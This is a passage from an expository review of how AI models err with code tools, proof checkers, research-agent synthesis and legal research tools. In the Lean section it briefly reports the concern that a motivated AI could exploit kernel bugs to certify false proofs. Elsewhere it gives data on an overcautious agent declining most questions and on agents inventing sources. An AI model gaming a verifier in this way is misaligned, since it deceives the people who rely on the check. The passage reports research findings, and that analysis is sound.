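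The interpreter runs whatever the model writes. Suppose a price of 100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The fall applies to the higher price of 120, so the correct program computes 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 96. A model that writes 100 + 20 − 20 gets 100. The interpreter reports no error, because the code is valid and the arithmetic is correct.

The simple model of accuracy can separate the two kinds of step. Suppose a problem takes a steps of setting up, each correct with probability u, and b steps of calculation, each correct with probability v. Without a tool,

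P(correct) = uᵃ × vᵇ

With an interpreter, the calculation no longer fails, but the model has to write working code, which it does with probability w:

P(correct) = uᵃ × w

If a model gets each of two setup steps right 95% of the time and each of fifty calculation steps right 99% of the time, its accuracy without a tool is about 55%. If it writes working code 97% of the time, using the tool raises accuracy to about 88%. With five hundred calculation steps, accuracy without the tool falls below 1%, while accuracy with it stays at about 88%. Even perfect code can't raise accuracy above about 90% (0.95²), because the tool doesn't correct a wrong setup.

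### A puzzle that needs thousands of small checks

The strongest evidence that tools fix reasoning errors comes from a task with very long calculations. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models a logic puzzle with rows of ones and zeros ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). A hidden rule labels each row 0 or 1. The rule has many terms, each using its own switch bit and three of twelve data bits. A term is true if all four of its bits are 1, and the row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms are true.

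The model receives the first g terms and 32 labeled rows, and has to identify the three data bits of the next term. In these rows the new term's switch is always on and the switches of all later terms are off. For each row, the model can count the known terms that are true. If the count is even but the label is 1, or odd but the label is 0, the new term must be true, so its three data bits must all be 1 in that row. After enough such rows, usually only three data bits remain possible.

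The prompt contains everything the model needs, so wrong answers are inference errors. As the depth of the problem, g, increases, the method stays the same but the calculation gets longer. At depth 255, about half of the known terms are switched on in each row, so the direct method takes about 4,000 checks. A model that got each check right 99.9% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of getting them all right.

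The table gives the number of correct answers out of the attempts that finished. A random guess would be right once in 220 attempts.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | With code | Claude Opus 4.8 | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Sol solved every problem at depth 15 without code, so it could find a working method. At greater depths it apparently failed to carry out the method. Server failures ended four of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255, and counting them as wrong would lower its score there to 88%.

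Code might have helped for reasons other than its execution, either because writing a program leads a model to think more systematically or because seeing the output gives it a chance to reconsider. To test these explanations, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, solve a step at depth 31 by running code. They then told the models they could no longer run code and asked for the next step. The successful program and its output stayed in the context, and the models could revise their answers three times. The smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0% over the revisions, and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%, which is about the rate of guessing.

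A correct program in the context did not help these models unless they could run it. This also limits the use of retrieved methods, since finding the right algorithm for this puzzle through search would not have helped the models either. The researchers did not repeat the test with Sol or Opus, which might manage a step at depth 32 without running code.

Execution also gave the models feedback. At depth 127, the larger Qwen3 model often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one had to run and correct its program several times. These extra rounds used relatively few tokens. At depth 31, average token use rose by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

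The puzzle suits a tool unusually well, because a short program solves it at any depth. A standard search algorithm also solves the path problems on which reasoning models collapsed when the chain of links grew too long. Many practical problems, by contrast, are difficult to set up but need only a short calculation. Koplow and colleagues leave it to later work to find tools that help as much with problems in ordinary language.

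### Correct answers with weaker arguments

Competition mathematics requires both setup and calculation. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compiles 1,679 competition problems that a language model classified as ones where Python code is useful but not sufficient. It tests seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a Python interpreter.

They also compared the quality of the reasoning. GPT-5 read two solutions by the same model, one written with the tool and one without, and chose the one with fewer errors. The researchers included only solutions with correct final answers, to separate the quality of the argument from the correctness of its result. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 chose the solution written with the tool.

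| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Comparisons won with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 |

GPT-5's classification of the errors in these solutions showed fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra with the tool but, in nearly all models, more gaps in logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying failure tool-induced myopia. The model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for instance by testing many cases and treating the pattern as proved.

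Even when a program computes every case correctly, a model can make an error by generalizing from those cases. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. After running a program that tests those forty cases, a model might conclude that the formula always gives a prime. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

In the formula above, the interpreter raises v to 1, but having it available may lower u. The evidence for a fall in u is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. GPT-5 judged the reasoning, although it was also one of the seven models being compared, and it may prefer solutions that look like conventional derivations. On average, the solutions without the tool won by only 52.4% to 47.6%.

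The results also varied a lot between models. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 accounted for more than four-fifths of the total gain in accuracy, while the other five gained an average of 1.3 points. These two were the only models whose solutions with the tool won more often than they lost. By this measure, the models that benefited most from the tool did not produce worse arguments when using it.

All seven models did worse with the tool on a second measure, the share of steps in the reference solutions that they left out, which rose on average from 46.2% to 48.8%. But a solution also omits those steps when it takes a different valid route, such as an exhaustive search through a finite number of cases where the reference solution uses algebra.

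The researchers read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54%. They had selected the most suspicious cases, so the figure confirms that the failure occurs but doesn't show how common it is. Solutions written with the tool also did worse in the comparisons when they contained more tool calls. The calls could have caused this, but models may also call the tool more often on problems whose proofs are hard for them.

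Training can change how a model uses its tool. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically, GPT-5 rated the new solutions better than the ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They then trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, one with a full derivation and one that relied on code. GPT-5 rated the trained model's solutions better 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

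### Gains that would have come without tools

A model that calls a tool and answers correctly may not have needed the tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. It writes a program that displays the photograph again, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answers. A model with no tools answers correctly from the same photograph.

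Guo and colleagues studied two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that write code to edit images or calculate. They compared each agent with the same agent prompted not to use code, and with a separate model trained without tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these alternatives. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

These percentages slightly overstate how dispensable the tools were, because the alternatives had two chances at each problem and could sometimes succeed by luck. Comparing the tool version with the code-free version alone removes the extra chance. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the tool version corrected a wrong answer from the code-free version 9.3% of the time and got wrong a question the code-free version had answered correctly 9.4% of the time. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

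The researchers also edited the agents' records before the final answer, removing only the code's result in one version and only the code in another. DeepEyesV2's pattern of right and wrong answers changed less when they removed the result than when they removed the code, so writing the call seems to have influenced this agent's answers more than the result did. Thyme depended slightly more on the result.

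In the logic puzzle, by contrast, the models failed almost completely without code. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In the image tests, the model can already see the picture, and a question about a glove leaves little for a program to compute. Both agents are also small, and larger models may have learned better when to call a tool.

A larger model improved more clearly with tools, but it also got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B search, web pages and Python for 11,572 questions about images. Overall accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1%. But 9.7% of the answers changed from right to wrong, which implies that about 12% changed from wrong to right. The comparison doesn't include a rerun, so it's unclear how many of these changes were due to chance.

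With tools, the model also wrote 60–90% less reasoning per turn. Pan and colleagues therefore added an optional action that sends the image and the evidence collected so far to a fresh call of the same model, without tools. This raised accuracy to 64.7%, twice the improvement from tools alone. By reasoning about the image again with the evidence from the tools, the model could recover some of what it had lost.

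Aggregate scores, including the gains of 8 to 17 points that tools brought on Humanity's Last Exam, do not show how many questions a model gained and how many it lost. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both for three open models in three harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. On 198 graduate-level science questions, each harness enabled Qwen3.5-27B to solve 8 to 13 questions that it had missed on its own, but made it fail on 18 to 36 that it had previously solved. The effect depends on the combination of model and harness, since one of the same harnesses improved Gemma-4-31B's scores on all five tests with fixed answers.

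Tools can also make a model less consistent while extending what it can do. Kimi K2.6, running in the OpenCode harness, attempted each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME mathematics competition four times. With tools, it solved every problem at least once but succeeded in only 104 of 120 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues removed the tools and the instructions for using them, it succeeded in 116, solving 29 problems on all four attempts but never solving the other one. The instructions, rather than the tools themselves, may have caused some of the additional failures.

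### What a proof checker guarantees

A Python interpreter computes the result of a formula without testing whether the formula fits the problem. A proof checker tests the argument itself. Most recent AI proofs use a checker called Lean, in which a person or a model writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps.

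The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime could not pass this test, because no chain of valid steps leads from forty verified cases to a statement about all n. A kernel also rejects the kind of logical gaps that GPT-5 found in the competition solutions.

A checker doesn't make the model any better at finding proofs, but it does identify the attempts that succeed. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is

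1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is only 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The checker automatically finds that proof among hundreds of wrong ones, so a model that usually reasons incorrectly can still produce a correct result. A failed attempt can also help the next one, because Lean reports where the proof failed.

Checking matters even more for long proofs, because small chances of error accumulate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

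The guarantee is limited because the kernel is itself software, and past bugs in it allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, and wants developers to fix them urgently. But as of 20 November 2026, no one had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had turned out to be wrong.

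### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. It would accept a proof that 100 + 20 − 20 = 100, which is true but gives the wrong price. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows what people still have to check.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. They reduced the question to one about polynomials. After T reads, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1.

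The conjecture concerns the influence of each bit. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) defines this as the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. It illustrates the idea with

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. No other bit has an influence above 0.02. The conjecture is that every such polynomial has a fairly influential bit, however many bits there are. If v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree, then there is a constant C such that, for every polynomial that isn't constant,

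largest influence ≥ (v / d)ᶜ

where the exponent c stands for that constant. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, updating the polynomial, and repeating until the remaining bits hardly matter.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

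A small change in the formal statement would have made the achievement worthless. The conjecture requires one constant that works for all polynomials. If the statement instead allowed a different constant for each polynomial, it would be trivially true. Every nonconstant polynomial has at least one bit with positive influence, and since v / d is never more than 1/4, raising it to a high enough power makes it smaller than that influence. Lean would accept a short proof of the altered statement, although it has no consequences for quantum computers.

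Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is far less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement needs only a few concepts, such as degree, variance and influence. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that Lean checked both the main theorem and the paper's formulation of the original conjecture. Including both makes it easier to confirm that PSI proved the intended result.

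Four specialists who had earlier settled a special case also read the proof and wrote their own exposition of it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) gives their understanding and the Lean certificate as the two reasons for believing the proof. Aaronson had not yet worked through it. An earlier attempt at a proof, in 2019, had turned out to contain a fallacy.

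Even a correct theorem with the intended meaning can lead to a false conclusion when people restate it in ordinary language. After the announcement, a computer scientist told a large audience online that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson points out that the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. Swayne notes that the theorem also counts reads of the input rather than total computing time. Lean had verified the theorem, but no one had used it to check whether the theorem implied the end of quantum supremacy.

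## Synthesis across many sources

A proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises. In most research, someone must first decide which premises to accept, because the sources are numerous, vary in quality and often conflict. Synthesis means selecting, weighing and reconciling sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states alone.

A multi-hop question may also require several sources, but the question determines which facts are needed, and those facts normally don't conflict. Comparing when two treaties entered into force requires two dates, but a history of why the Vienna Convention took so long to enter into force has no set list of required facts. Its writer has to choose among many documents, decide how far to trust each one, and explain why they disagree.

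Suppose that two trials test the same vitamin supplement. The first enrolled people with a vitamin deficiency, and 10% of those who didn't take the supplement broke a bone, compared with 6% of those who did. The second enrolled people without the deficiency, and 5% broke a bone in both groups. If the trials were otherwise similar, the supplement probably helps only people with the deficiency, which would explain why the results seem to conflict. Neither trial could show this alone. In a town where a fifth of the people have the deficiency, giving everyone the supplement would prevent fractures in about 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0% = 0.8% of them, whereas averaging the two trials would give 2%.

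If a search returns only the first trial, the agent's mistake starts with a retrieval error. If the agent cites that trial for a claim about the whole population, it makes a support error. If it has both trials and averages them, it makes an inference error.

Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) tested synthesis without the search step in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They took findings from 100 systematic reviews, which are expert summaries of the studies on a medical question, and gave models the same studies the experts had used. Even with these studies, all the models gave overconfident answers and, unlike the experts, trusted low-quality findings too much. Performance tended to fall as the input got longer, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning improved it consistently. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may weigh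 studies better.

### A few passages or the whole text

Ordinary RAG gives a model a handful of passages, which suits a question whose answer is in one place. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HAWKBENCH*, tested how well this works when the evidence is more scattered. Their 1,600 questions concern textbooks, novels, contracts, financial reports and scientific papers, with 400 questions at each of four levels:

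- Level 1 asks for a stated fact.
- Level 2 asks for a fact about something that the question describes without naming, so the system has to identify it first.
- Level 3 asks for an explanation that draws on several passages, such as how recent techniques help language models process long texts.
- Level 4 asks a broad question with evidence throughout the text, such as how recent techniques have affected a research field.

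The researchers adapted these levels from the ranking by Zhao, Yang and colleagues. In their version, the third and fourth levels require synthesis.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered all the questions, using either the whole text or a fixed number of retrieved passages. In another method, MemoRAG, a second model first processes the whole text into a compressed memory, which then guides the search. At levels 1 and 2, the scores measure word overlap with a reference answer. At levels 3 and 4, a language model checks what share of the reference's sentences the answer supports and what share of the answer's sentences agree with the reference. The score is the average of the two shares.

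| Level | Whole text | 5 passages | 10 passages | 50 passages | MemoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 22.8 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 33.5 | 30.4 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 34.7 | 35.0 |

With five passages, RAG beats the whole text by 45 points at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, but trails by 15 at level 4. These gaps are hard to compare because the scoring changes after level 2. On a second word-overlap measure, used at every level, RAG leads at levels 1 and 2 and trails at levels 3 and 4.

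But five passages are too few for a broad question. With fifty, the level 4 score rises to 34.7, slightly above the score for the whole text, while the level 1 score is far lower than with five or ten. With the best number of passages at each level, RAG's lead still shrinks from 58 points at level 1 to 1.5 at level 4, but RAG stays ahead throughout. Much of the deficit at level 4 therefore came from retrieval errors, because the search returned too little of the text.

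Qian and colleagues show that picking out a few passages helps less as the evidence becomes more scattered. They did not test the model without any text, so their results don't measure the overall benefit of grounding. The reference answers may also favor methods that take in a lot of text, because language models drafted the answers for levels 3 and 4 from up to 120,000 tokens at a time before people edited them.

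### Failures in finished reports

Deep research agents attempt synthesis on a larger scale in their reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 such reports and sorted their failures into 14 types, a scheme called DEFT. The agents included products from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity as well as open systems.

DEFT groups its 14 failure types under reasoning, retrieval and generation. The retrieval group includes failures to reconcile sources and verify claims, which can happen even when the search has worked, so the table regroups the types by kind of error. The table's category of support errors is broad and includes claims with an invented source or none.

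| Kind of error | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Too little outside information (16%) | 16% |
| Support | Invented content (19%), lack of verification (9%) | 28% |
| Inference | Shallow analysis (11%), misunderstood request (11%), rigid plan (6%), lack of rigor (4%), unreconciled sources (3%), poor use of available evidence (2%), narrow scope (1%) | 38% |
| Presentation | Wrong style or format (11%), poorly presented evidence (3%), padding (3%), poor structure (2%) | 18% |

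By this count, failed or missing searches account for only about a sixth of the failures. But several failure types could belong in another row. The OPPO team found that shallow analysis tended to occur with too little searching. If missing material caused the shallow analysis, the retrieval and inference shares would both be about 27%. Failing to reconcile sources, the error most specific to synthesis, makes up 3% of the failures.

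A single label can also cover a sequence of errors. One agent had to review twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors using bibliographic databases it could not access. It kept to its original plan of 11 chapters and filled them with material it had generated itself. The OPPO team classified this as a rigid plan, although the problem began with missing sources and ended in unsupported claims. Some tasks make invention likely, such as one that called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches and writes can't conduct.

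Language models did much of the labeling. To check it, four experts labeled reports from two of the agents, and the team compared their labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is fairly high, but the team measured it only for DEFT's three broad groups. The regrouped shares depend on the 14 narrower types, for which the team gives no comparable figures.

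The shares also vary greatly between agents. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two systems on the 100 tasks from which the OPPO team had developed its own tasks. GPT-5 then checked the record of each run for three types of failure and could assign more than one to the same report.

| Reports with | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
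|---|---|---|
| Neglected contradiction or reliance on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the original goal | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Unsupported synthesis is a support error in the loose sense. The other two failure types are mostly inference errors, because the model usually had the conflicting sources or the user's instructions in its context. Under this classification, support errors make up 29% of the failures in Open Deep Research and 73% in Step Deep Research. The scheme has no category for retrieval errors in research reports.

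The two systems use different software and models, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. Open Deep Research runs on GPT-5, the same model as the judge, so the judge may have been lenient toward it. Yu and colleagues give no figure for how often people agreed with the judge.

They suggest that errors compound in Step Deep Research, because reports that neglected a contradiction often contained unsupported synthesis too. The two failures occurred together in 18 reports, which is about the number expected by chance if 23% of reports have one failure and 80% have the other. The evidence for a connection is stronger in Open Deep Research, where the failures occurred together in 9 reports, compared with the 2 or 3 expected by chance.

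### How errors combine in one report

In one of these tasks, an agent had to assess whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can measurably affect its region's economy. The agent quoted ratios of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat for two classes of airport, then estimated that 500,000 seats would create 1,560 jobs, although the ratios give 5,700 and 2,500. A search result had put direct spending for the airport in Rapid City at $295 million, but the agent's report gave $153 million without explaining the difference. The report also attributed precise figures to several documents that the agent had been unable to open.

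A calculator could have corrected the multiplication, but not the choice of ratio. It also could not have explained the gap between the spending figures, which may have covered different years or kinds of spending.

Researchers classify such a report differently depending on how they count errors. Yu and colleagues record both unsupported synthesis and a neglected contradiction. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with scientific papers, counts only the first error in each failed attempt. It uses the term "reasoning error" only when the agent has found the evidence and read it correctly. If leaving the documents unopened was the first error, *EpiBench* would count the airport report as a retrieval failure and would not count its faulty job estimate.

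### Unsupported claims along the way

An agent can also make mistakes that don't appear in its final report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split the visible records of six agents into individual claims and planned actions, then checked them against the retrieved documents and the user's question. They call their scheme PING, for propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding hallucinations.

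The test has 100 questions. The researchers chose 75 of them because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The rates in the table therefore describe unusually hard cases.

| Failure | Measured as a share of | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that no retrieved document supports | Claims | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Claim that cites the wrong retrieved document | Claims | 7.5% | 21.4% |
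| Neglected part of the question | Conditions in the question | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Action that departs from the question | Planned actions | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Action based on an earlier hallucination | Planned actions | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The first two rows are support errors in the loose sense, and the next two are inference errors. The last row describes how an error of any kind spreads. The rates have different denominators, so they can't be converted into shares of all errors. PING also leaves out retrieval errors because it treats the search engine as external to the agent.

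The two rates for claims share a denominator, though, so we can add them for each agent. In total, 22% to 32% of claims lacked proper support, depending on the agent. For a third to two-thirds of those claims, the agent had already retrieved another document that did support them, so correcting the error requires only citing that document instead.

Agents can avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer, but the most cautious ones in this test declined too often. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the 25 answerable short-answer questions correctly. Google's agent answered 12% of the answerable ones correctly and never rejected an unanswerable one.

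Automatic judges produced these rates too. The claim checker was right 95% of the time on a standard fact-checking test and 87% of the time on a scientific one. Two annotators reviewed all the labels for 20 research records. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items at first, and in about 4% after three rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions. They apparently used the same 20 records each time, so the judge may make more mistakes on new ones.

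### Early and repeated evidence

How an agent selects and weighs sources also depends on which retrieved passages it uses. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far more passages from early searches than from later ones, even when the results improved. An agent that first found the trial of people with a vitamin deficiency might therefore give too little weight to the other trial.

In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the record. This resembles how models continue their own mistakes in the running-total task. But early errors have more later steps to affect, so some of the imbalance would arise in any long process.

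The researchers also conclude that agents prefer repeated information, which would be a serious flaw in synthesis because ten web pages about the same trial are still evidence from one trial. They grouped similar passages into clusters. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones.

However, a cluster counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so larger clusters had more chances to be counted. If an agent had a 10% chance of using each passage, regardless of the others, it would ignore 90% of clusters with one passage and 73% of clusters with three. The observed gap could therefore arise without any preference for repetition.

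### Missing pages and misused pages

Questions with short, known answers make it easier to separate search failures from later ones, because a program can check whether the agent found the right page. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent's wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if no relevant page appeared in its search results. It counts as a selection failure if one appeared but the agent didn't open it, and as a synthesis failure if the agent did open one.

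In one selection failure, the results for a question about the Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India, included three of the four relevant pages. The agent instead read parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

Retrieval failures accounted for about two-thirds of the wrong answers on a set of difficult questions about 100,000 web pages, or 43–47% of all questions. Synthesis failures accounted for most of the wrong answers on two sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, or 48–60% of all questions. The proportion of each evidently depends on how hard the evidence is to find, so DEFT's 16% for retrieval can't be used as a general estimate.

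The synthesis figures overstate the number of inference errors. A wrong answer counted as a synthesis failure if the agent had opened at least one relevant page, even if the question required two or more. The scoring also rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. These questions rarely require an agent to weigh conflicting sources, so "synthesis" in this breakdown mostly means extracting and combining facts.

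*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adjusts for how often agents perform each kind of step. Agents search often, but each search has a relatively low risk of error. The risk per step is much higher when agents make decisions or finalize their answers. Some less frequent errors, including missed checks, were also more likely to accompany a failed task. A developer who starts with the most frequent error might therefore fix one that does less harm.

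### Fixes with measured effects

All three studies of research agents recommend verification. The OPPO team wants agents to cross-check critical facts before writing, Yu and colleagues propose separate stages for checking and repair, and Zhan and colleagues call for correction early in the process. None of the three tested whether a verification pass reduces errors. A second pass did help in *ReVision*, but on questions about images rather than research reports.

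Zhan and colleagues tested a stronger model by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and running it on 20 questions. The share of evidence use that came from early searches barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.4%. The share of error propagation that occurred late also barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. They infer that these patterns come from the agent's workflow. But the figures describe when errors spread, not how many there were, so GPT-5 may still have made fewer errors.

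Wang and colleagues improved an agent's access to pages with a system called Sieve, which lets the agent restrict a search to fields such as titles and section headings. The agent then sees each page's headings with a 25-word extract, and can open one section instead of the whole page. Sieve reduced selection failures on all three question sets. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.1 points over the best conventional setup, while using 21–51% fewer tokens. Removing the extracts lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points.

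Synthesis failures stayed about as common as before. As the common view would predict, Sieve helped the agent reach the evidence but did not make it noticeably better at using it.

On broad questions, giving the model more of the text can help. At level 4 of HawkBench, MemoRAG scored almost twice as high as RAG with five passages, but it took about twenty times as long per question. Increasing RAG's passages from five to fifty worked almost as well.

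## Judgment in law, medicine and forecasting

Judgment means weighing considerations when even complete and accurate sources do not settle a decision. Guidelines for chronic kidney disease advise many patients to limit protein, while guidelines for undernourished older adults advise them to eat more of it. A dietitian whose patient belongs to both groups can look up both rules but still has to decide how much weight to give each.

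*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) borrows a related distinction from research on group decisions, between "demonstrable" tasks, whose answers people can prove, and "judgmental" tasks, which have no objectively verifiable solution. An experimenter cannot supply oracle evidence for a purely judgmental task, because no set of documents is enough to settle the answer. Wrong answers are also harder to identify, so the results depend more on the scoring method.

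Some researchers ask experts to rate the work. Experts can give credit for a good argument about a debatable point, but they disagree with one another, and polished writing may impress them. Other researchers use exam questions with an official key, which makes scoring objective but limits the test to cases the exam's writers considered settled. Researchers who study forecasting wait to see what happens. A sound forecast can fail through bad luck, so they need many questions to distinguish skill from chance.

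### Legal research tools

Legal publishers have advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate invented cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations from its assistant, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't pick the ones on which the tools failed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The other 150 asked about legal doctrine, or about rules that vary between courts or have changed over time.

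The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or didn't cite sources for its key claims. A separate grader agreed with their verdicts on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

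| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool, which apparently ran on GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of retrieval. But some of the drop came from Westlaw's tool answering fewer questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

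Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. A longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors just as often per word, the share of its complete answers containing an error would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Length therefore explains somewhat less than half of the difference between the two tools' rates.

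### Why the legal tools failed

Each tool displays the documents its search returned. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the hallucinated answers to infer what caused each error. For each tool, the table gives the percentage of hallucinations that each cause contributed to. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
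|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the overall rates shows that poor searches contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. So Westlaw's search wasn't noticeably worse, and nearly all of its extra hallucinations involved faulty reasoning. The common view describes Westlaw fairly well but not Lexis+ AI, where search was the most frequent problem.

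In many of the reasoning errors, the model misread a passage. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. If the model had the full passage, this is an inference error but not a failure of judgment, because the passage is clear about who made the statement. The researchers couldn't see exactly which text each model received, so some apparent reasoning errors may have come from excerpts that left out the decisive sentence.

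Some searches failed because the system hadn't analyzed the legal problem. One bar exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Practical Law's search returned documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. Both searches matched the words of the question, and would have done so even with a better database.

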